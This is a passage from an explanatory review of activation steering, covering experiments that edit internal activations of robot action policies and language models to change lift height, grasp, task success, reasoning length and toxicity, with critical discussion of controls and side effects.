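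The formula guarantees the probe's reading but not the robot's behaviour. With steering, the lift stayed within both the upper and the lower limit far more often than without it, and the robot still completed most tasks. Changing the instruction hardly helped. Simply altering the commanded movements also worked well, so controlling height is not by itself a strong reason to edit activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues report no random-vector control for these runs.

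Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5's action expert and multiplied single features by various factors. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the maximum lift of a bowl by 6.1 centimetres in one task, and multiplying another by 1.5 raised it by 7.2 centimetres in a second task. The robot completed both tasks every time. But one of the two features came from a random sample, so a large effect on height is not evidence that a feature represents height.

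In a follow-up from new starting positions, amplifying a different feature raised the bowl 0.9 centimetres higher than no steering and 2.2 centimetres higher than amplifying a random feature by the same factor. A feature for lifting a milk carton did no better than a random one. When Jin and colleagues gave the robot an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature did not produce the lift by itself. The feature could adjust a movement the policy was already making, but there is no sign that it could start one.

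### Colour, grasp and choice of object

Jin and colleagues also tested Häon and colleagues' method on colour. They placed a robot arm in front of a cluster of red chips and a cluster of yellow chips and gave it the instruction "Approach the chips". They activated six value vectors for red words such as "crimson" and "scarlet", six for yellow words or six random ones, again with a coefficient of 10. Over ten runs per condition, the effects of the colour vectors overlapped with those of the random vectors, and the colour vectors did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

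The chosen vectors beat both controls in the earlier trial but not in this one, and differences between the set-ups may explain why. Here the vectors faced much stronger competition from the instruction, because this policy normally uses colour words to determine where to go. "Low" and "slow" also describe how to move, whereas a colour has to be linked to a place, so strengthening "red" throughout the network may not direct the arm to the red chips.

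The policies also differ. In π0-FAST, the network that contains the value vectors also produces the actions. In π0.5, a separate action expert produces the actions, and the backbone that contains the vectors influences it only indirectly. When Jin and colleagues removed single autoencoder features from the backbone in simulation, average success fell by less than 3 percentage points, but removing highly active features from the action expert reduced it almost to zero. Each trial had ten runs per condition, so both trials' results could easily be correct.

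Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiments help to separate these explanations because they used value vectors in π0.5 to influence which object the robot picked up and how it held it. The bottle test used 100 simulated runs per method, and the other three tests used 50 runs per method on a real arm.

| Preferred behaviour | No steering | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
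| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Value vectors nearly always led the robot to the glass bowl, so the method can work with π0.5's design and when the robot must choose a target. But the vectors made the robot use the preferred grasp of the bottle much less often. The failure with colours therefore looks like one example of a general problem, which is that a vector's top words poorly predict its effect on the arm. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

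The probe directions did best in all four tests, but they were also based on more information. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted them to labelled runs of the unsteered policy, whereas the value vectors came from words alone. These tests had no random-vector control either, although a random push seems unlikely to produce the right choice 50 times out of 50 in two separate tests. In the blender and oven tests, a run counted as a success if the robot handled the right object, even if it didn't finish the task.

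### Success and failure as the two groups

Researchers can steer a policy towards whatever distinguishes successful runs from failed ones, instead of choosing a property such as height. The method in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, which did no better than chance in the gridworld, was designed for this use. *COAST* recorded activations in 15 runs of each task and compared two ways of using them.

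The baseline is contrastive steering, which adds the mean difference in activations between successful and failed runs. COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix instead. Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. The matrix can reduce an activation's existing components along many directions, each by a different amount, but it can't add new ones. For example, adding (2, 0) to the activations (10, 10) and (−10, 10) gives (12, 10) and (−8, 10), while a matrix that keeps the first number and reduces the second by 30 percent gives (10, 7) and (−10, 7).

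COAST sets these controls by how much the activations vary. For each group of runs, it builds a filter that keeps a share

λ / (λ + a⁻²)

of each direction, where λ is the variance along that direction and a is an adjustable constant. It then combines the two filters to favour directions that vary in successful runs but not in failed ones. If the filters have the same main directions and keep shares s and f of one of them, the combined share is

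c = 1 / [1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1]

When s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, c is 0.82. When both are 0.9, c is 0.10. Applying c at full strength would disrupt the policy, so COAST multiplies the activation along each direction by 1 − β + βc. With β at 0.3, the activation keeps 95 percent of its size along the first direction and 73 percent along the second.

The filters use the variance around each group's own average, so they don't capture the difference between the two averages, which is the only information the baseline uses. The next table gives average success rates for the version of COAST that uses one matrix throughout each run. LIBERO, MetaWorld and RoboCasa are sets of simulated tasks.

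| Policy and tasks | No steering | Mean difference | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 62% | 71% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% |

The largest gains came from policies that had not finished training. Fully trained policies hardly ever fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so the researchers used versions from earlier in training, such as a π0.5 that had completed 2,000 of 30,000 training steps on LIBERO. The fully trained RoboCasa policies gained 13 to 16 percentage points. On a real arm, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of about 40 points over three tasks, with 15 trials per task.

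The researchers say that they chose the settings on one group of runs and tested them on another, but some of their table captions describe the best result of a sweep, which would exaggerate the gains. Selection alone is unlikely to explain COAST's improvement, because random control matrices with the same strengths but random directions were also scored by the best result of a sweep, and on average they did slightly worse than no steering (58 against 59 percent for GR00T, and 55 against 58 percent for π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks).

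What the matrix represents is less clear. A matrix fitted to setting up a coffee mug raised success at opening a drawer by 60 points, while the matrix fitted to the drawer task itself raised it by 14. The researchers found that transfer worked better between tasks whose failed runs had similar activations, so the matrix may partly suppress faults that many tasks share.

### Recovering performance under changed conditions

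In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) made tasks harder for a fully trained π0.5 by changing the background or swapping the positions of objects. They chose 15 simulated tasks in which the policy still succeeded about 10 to 85 percent of the time, and collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each.

The action expert has a separate vector, or token, for each movement in the sequence that it is planning. For every layer and token, Lei and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise failure, then used its weights v as a steering direction. In each layer, they steered only the token whose classifier was most accurate, and only in the last refinement step. The new activation is

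r + sα (|r| / |v|) v

where r is the old activation, α is between 0.03 and 0.20, and the sign s is +1 or −1. The added vector is thus 3 to 20 percent as long as the activation. They chose α for each task from trial runs, then measured success over 150 runs.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No steering | 44.4% |
| One random direction | 44.0% |
| Best of 16 sampled action sequences | 58.6% |
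| Mean difference, random token in each layer | 56.5% |
| Classifier weights, random token in each layer | 57.3% |
| Mean difference, selected tokens | 62.6% |
| Classifier weights, selected tokens | 66.2% |

Selecting the tokens improved success by 6 to 9 points, while replacing the mean difference with classifier weights improved it by only 1 to 4. The mean difference was better on five of the 15 tasks, including putting a wine bottle on a cabinet (94 percent success against 68). Sampling 16 action sequences and picking the one another classifier scored highest also raised success considerably, but took about eight times as long.

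A mean difference therefore added 18 points here, compared with at most 10 in the COAST trials. The tasks and policies differ, and so does the way the researchers applied the vector. In the sweep the COAST researchers describe for Diffusion Policy, the added vector had a length of at most 1, regardless of the activations' length. Their baseline may have been too weak in some cases, which would make COAST's advantage look larger than it is.

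Lei and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm in front of an unfamiliar background, with 50 attempts per task. Successes rose from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 for pulling out a USB connector. On Cosmos Policy, which generates actions with a video model, the method raised average success over eight tasks from 35.4 to 55.4 percent. Neither *RoboIRS* nor the COAST study compares steering with changing the instruction.

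In six of the 15 simulated tasks and both tasks on the real arm, Lei and colleagues added the classifier's weights to the activations, which is surprising because those weights point towards failure. Doing so raised success at putting milk in a basket from 19 to 73 percent. The classifier therefore identified a direction that affects success, but not whether to add or subtract it. The researchers suggest that the direction represents some factor that a task needs in the right amount, and that some tasks have too little of it and others too much. Another possibility, which nobody has tested, is that adding the weights makes the policy correct its movement as if something were going wrong.

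Lei and colleagues faced a similar choice with Cosmos Policy. They had trained its classifiers on activations divided by their standard deviations σ, so they had to convert the weights back to the original units. Probes and offsets depend differently on units, so treating the weights as a probe means dividing each one by σ, while treating them as an offset means multiplying by σ. Dividing worked better on five tasks and multiplying on three.

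The directions also seem specific to particular mistakes. A vector fitted to the task of putting a bowl on a plate against a new background also helped when the objects, rather than the background, had changed, raising success from 62 to 86 percent when they had changed places. In both cases the robot's usual mistake was a poor grip. But a vector that stopped the robot from confusing alphabet soup with butter lowered its success at picking up the soup to 46 percent in a scene where it tended to take the salad dressing instead.

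## Steering language models, including those trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is also a policy, because it outputs a probability for each possible next token given the text so far. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, and many then train it further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

### From the maze to GPT-2

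Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the maze experiments, applied the same subtraction to a language model in *Activation Addition*. They used GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. They ran it on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a third prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a compliment instead of an insult.

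In a larger test, they subtracted the activations for an empty prompt from those for "weddings" and generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said". When they added the resulting vector at the best of the model's 48 layers, more than 90 percent of the continuations contained a word related to weddings, compared with about 2 percent without it. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to unrelated factual questions.

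Two prompts differ in many accidental ways, unlike the paired mazes, so most later studies use contrastive steering with many pairs of prompts.

### One trained vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) asked how much of reinforcement learning's benefit fixed vectors can provide. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total of activations, called the residual stream. The researchers froze all the model's weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream after each layer. The vectors started at zero and were the same for every problem and token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they reported that the vectors added 0.0016 percent more parameters, or roughly 130,000.

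During training, the model wrote several solutions y to each problem x. A solution earned a reward r of 1 if it gave the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The vectors s then moved in the direction

average of (r − b) ∇s log π(y | x)

where b is the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions were correct, each correct one would have a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Poupart and colleagues used the same principle for their policy-gradient vectors, but they averaged the slopes once over recorded runs. Here the model wrote new solutions after every update.

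The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on other problems from the same set. LoRA, which was also used in the chess experiments, trains a small number of weights.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
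| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors came within about 5 points of full training in three models and beat it in the fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Changing all the weights can achieve anything the vectors can, so the full training of Qwen2.5-1.5B probably stopped well short of its potential. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training fewer numbers protected the model from overfitting, and they acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the vectors matched full training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fell 5 to 7 points short in the other three models.

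The scores before training understate what the models could do. A solution counted as correct only if the model put its answer in a box, which a model trained just to predict text is unlikely to do. Some of the rise from 1.5 to 51.4 percent is therefore probably due to formatting.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), used harder tests and a larger Qwen model. It averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, including problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The trained models sampled each token at random according to its probability. The table gives the original models' scores both with sampling and with the most likely token chosen every time.

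| Model | Original, sampling | Original, most likely token | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

With sampling throughout, the vectors reproduced 97 percent of the gain from full training in Qwen and 96 percent in Llama. But always choosing the most likely token, without any training, would have given Llama two thirds of the gain from full training, and Qwen only about a third. Reward training may therefore have helped Llama largely by making it less erratic.

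### What reward training changed

The vectors contain no information about any particular problem, so the frozen network must solve it. Meral and colleagues found that fixed vectors also reproduced most of the effect of reinforcement learning in image generators. Sinii and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly strengthens reasoning skills the model already has.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. It relies on the assumption that a vector can only amplify features already in the network, which Sinii and colleagues state but do not test. The experiment shows that fixed vectors can replace full training, but it does not show that full training shifts the activations in the same way. Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors directly on the reward, whereas Meral and colleagues fitted theirs to the behaviour of a model already trained with reward. The experiment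 was also limited to small open models and mathematics, so it provides little evidence about skills that a model lacks at the start.

To find out what the vectors do, Sinii and colleagues trained them one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector in one of the best middle layers raised average accuracy to about 40 percent. A vector in the last layer raised it to 29.4 percent, which achieved about half of the gain from full training.

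The last-layer vector is the easiest to interpret, because no later layer processes it and it can only make some tokens more likely than others. It mainly made the model begin its solution with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama the favoured word was "Step". Adding it to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector when the model always chose the most likely token, perhaps because the vector kept changing token probabilities after the first word. The vectors in the middle layers improved accuracy more, and nobody has found such a simple explanation for them.

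The experiments also count against a single "reasoning direction" that runs through the whole network. Adding a vector at one layer shifted the activations at the next layer in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The shifts spread out as they passed through further layers and ended up almost at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers. Within a layer, the direction still mattered. When the researchers trained new vectors at right angles to the original ones at layers 14 and 15, neither worked as well.

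Vectors often worked in related models too. Those trained in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B produced 74 percent of the usual gain in the instruction-tuned version, and the figure was 55 percent between the same two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at mathematics.

### How long a model thinks

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they usually write more for harder problems. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations encode the length of its reasoning before the reasoning begins. One of the five models tested, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. The other four, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning.

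A linear probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens from a model's activations at the marker that opens the reasoning. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the actual numbers. This alone doesn't show that the model plans a length, because the probe may have detected only how difficult each problem was.

The problems came in five levels of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the mean activations for level 1 from those for each of the other levels:

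rᵢ = mean for level i − mean for level 1

The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.99. Their lengths increased with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tokens the model needed. Some of the agreement comes from the method, because all four vectors were computed by subtracting the same mean. If level 1 lay far from the others, the vectors would point in similar directions however the other levels were arranged. Comparing the vectors between consecutive levels would be a stricter test.

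The intervention is better evidence. The researchers averaged the four vectors and added the result, scaled by coefficients from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative coefficients shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while positive ones lengthened the reasoning. The final answer stayed about the same length. The vector worked partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning.

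This vector therefore works both when added and when subtracted, unlike either maze vector. Contrastive steering failed in the gridworld because the activations at the fork were identical whichever route the agent took. This vector avoids that problem because the two groups contain different questions, so their activations differ before the model writes anything.

Longer reasoning improved the answers only slightly. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. The largest gain on any benchmark was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, or fewer than two more correct answers out of 30. Larger coefficients did not help further and sometimes made the answers worse.

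### Uneven effects

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tests contrastive steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The average effect was usually in the intended direction, but steering had the opposite effect on between 29 and 43 percent of individual questions. This share ranged from 3 percent in some sets to 50 percent in others.

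The vectors were more reliable when the differences between the paired examples agreed in direction. If these differences all have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is c, then with many pairs the steering vector, which is their mean, has a length of about √c. The average cosine between a single difference and the steering vector is also about √c. If c is 0.81, a typical difference lies about 26 degrees from the vector. If c is 0.25, the angle is 60 degrees, and the vector represents the examples poorly. Researchers can calculate this angle before steering. Steering also worked better when the two groups of examples overlapped less along the vector.

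The thesis compared seven ways of writing the prompts and found that the resulting vectors for the same behaviour differed greatly, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well. They may have shared a small component that affected the behaviour, while differing in larger components that had no effect on it. For example, the vectors (1, 3.5, 0) and (1, 0, 3.5) have a cosine of only 0.08, but they have the same effect if later layers use only the first number. A vector that works is therefore not necessarily the only direction that produces a behaviour. Sinii and colleagues also cite an experiment that found more than 800 vectors at right angles to each other, all of which made a model write code.

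A direction that works in an ordinary model may also fail in a reasoning model. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* describes tests on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as problems that invite people to ignore how common something is. In a Llama model, raising the steering coefficient from −5 to +5 steadily reduced the share of tempting answers from 69 to 31 percent. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of intervention changed the share only slightly and without a steady trend, and at one layer the share varied by 5 points. The experiments on reasoning length show that distilled models do respond to some vectors. The vectors here may have been too short for this model, or the model may have corrected an initial tendency toward the tempting answer while reasoning.

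### Loss of general ability

A vector strong enough to change a model's style can also damage its other abilities. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared methods for making a model's text less toxic. They adjusted each method's settings to reduce toxicity while keeping the wording varied, and checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and a large increase can indicate less fluent writing. The table shows the results for activation addition.

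| Model | Toxic continuations | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% → 1.1% | 54.5% → 35.8% | 8.95 → 11.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% → 0.6% | 66.0% → 47.8% | 6.74 → 12.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3% → 0.2% | 79.4% → 61.2% | 8.30 → 10.81 |

All three models lost more than 18 points on MMLU, so the wedding vector's negligible effect on factual questions doesn't show that activation addition preserves a model's knowledge in general. A later method, Mean-AcT, reduced Gemma's toxic continuations to 0.5 percent without changing its MMLU score, but it had no clear effect on toxicity in Qwen2.5-14B.

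### Local linearity

Transformers contain many nonlinear operations, so it isn't obvious why the same vector should have a similar effect on different texts. For a small step v, the output of a transformer block φ changes approximately as

φ(z + v) ≈ φ(z) + Jv

where z stands for the activations entering the block and J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of slopes at z. If J were the same for every text, adding v would always change the block's output by the same Jv.

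Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using different prompts. They compared the directions in which each Jacobian produces its largest changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where prompts on the same subject scored about 0.5. Other models gave similar results.

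The score compares the directions of the changes in the output but not the input directions that cause them, which matter for steering. Suppose one Jacobian maps a step along (1, 0) to a change along (1, 0), while another maps that step to zero and maps a step along (0, 1) to the same change. The two would get a perfect score of 1, even though a steering vector along (1, 0) would work only with the first.

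A practical test supplies some of the missing evidence. Skifstad and colleagues computed the Jacobians once, at the average activations for non-toxic text, and used them to plan the steering of new texts. At each layer their method adds

u = (β − v · z) K v

where v is the mean difference scaled to length 1, v · z is the current reading and β is the target. The matrix K takes into account how later layers will transform the change. Without K, the formula would be the correction that Buurmeijer and colleagues applied to robots. With it, toxic continuations fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent in the three models, and MMLU scores changed by about 1 point at most. A simpler controller with the same targets but no Jacobians left 0.6 to 0.8 percent. The Jacobians must therefore carry over to new texts to some extent. The method was not free of side effects, since perplexity in Gemma rose to 12.26,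 and steering Qwen2.5-14B towards truthful answers cost it 7 points on MMLU.

Local linearity can be only part of the explanation. The Jacobians agreed least in the middle layers of Gemma, but the best single vectors for mathematics in Qwen were in the middle of the network. Small deviations also build up from block to block, which is consistent with how the shifts in Sinii and colleagues' experiments spread over many layers.

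### Days of the week

Some concepts have no single direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that several language models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Changing the position on the circle inside these two models affected their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, so the models use the circle to calculate the answer.

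A simplified example shows how this affects vector arithmetic. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday should give Friday, but it gives about (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and in a direction between Wednesday and Thursday. Averaging over more examples doesn't help, because the seven offsets from each day to the next add up to zero, so contrastive steering would produce no vector for "one day later". The correct operation is a rotation by a seventh of a circle, which requires a matrix.

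Addition can still move the model to a particular day. On this circle, adding three times Friday's vector to any day's vector gives a result closer in direction to Friday than to any other day.
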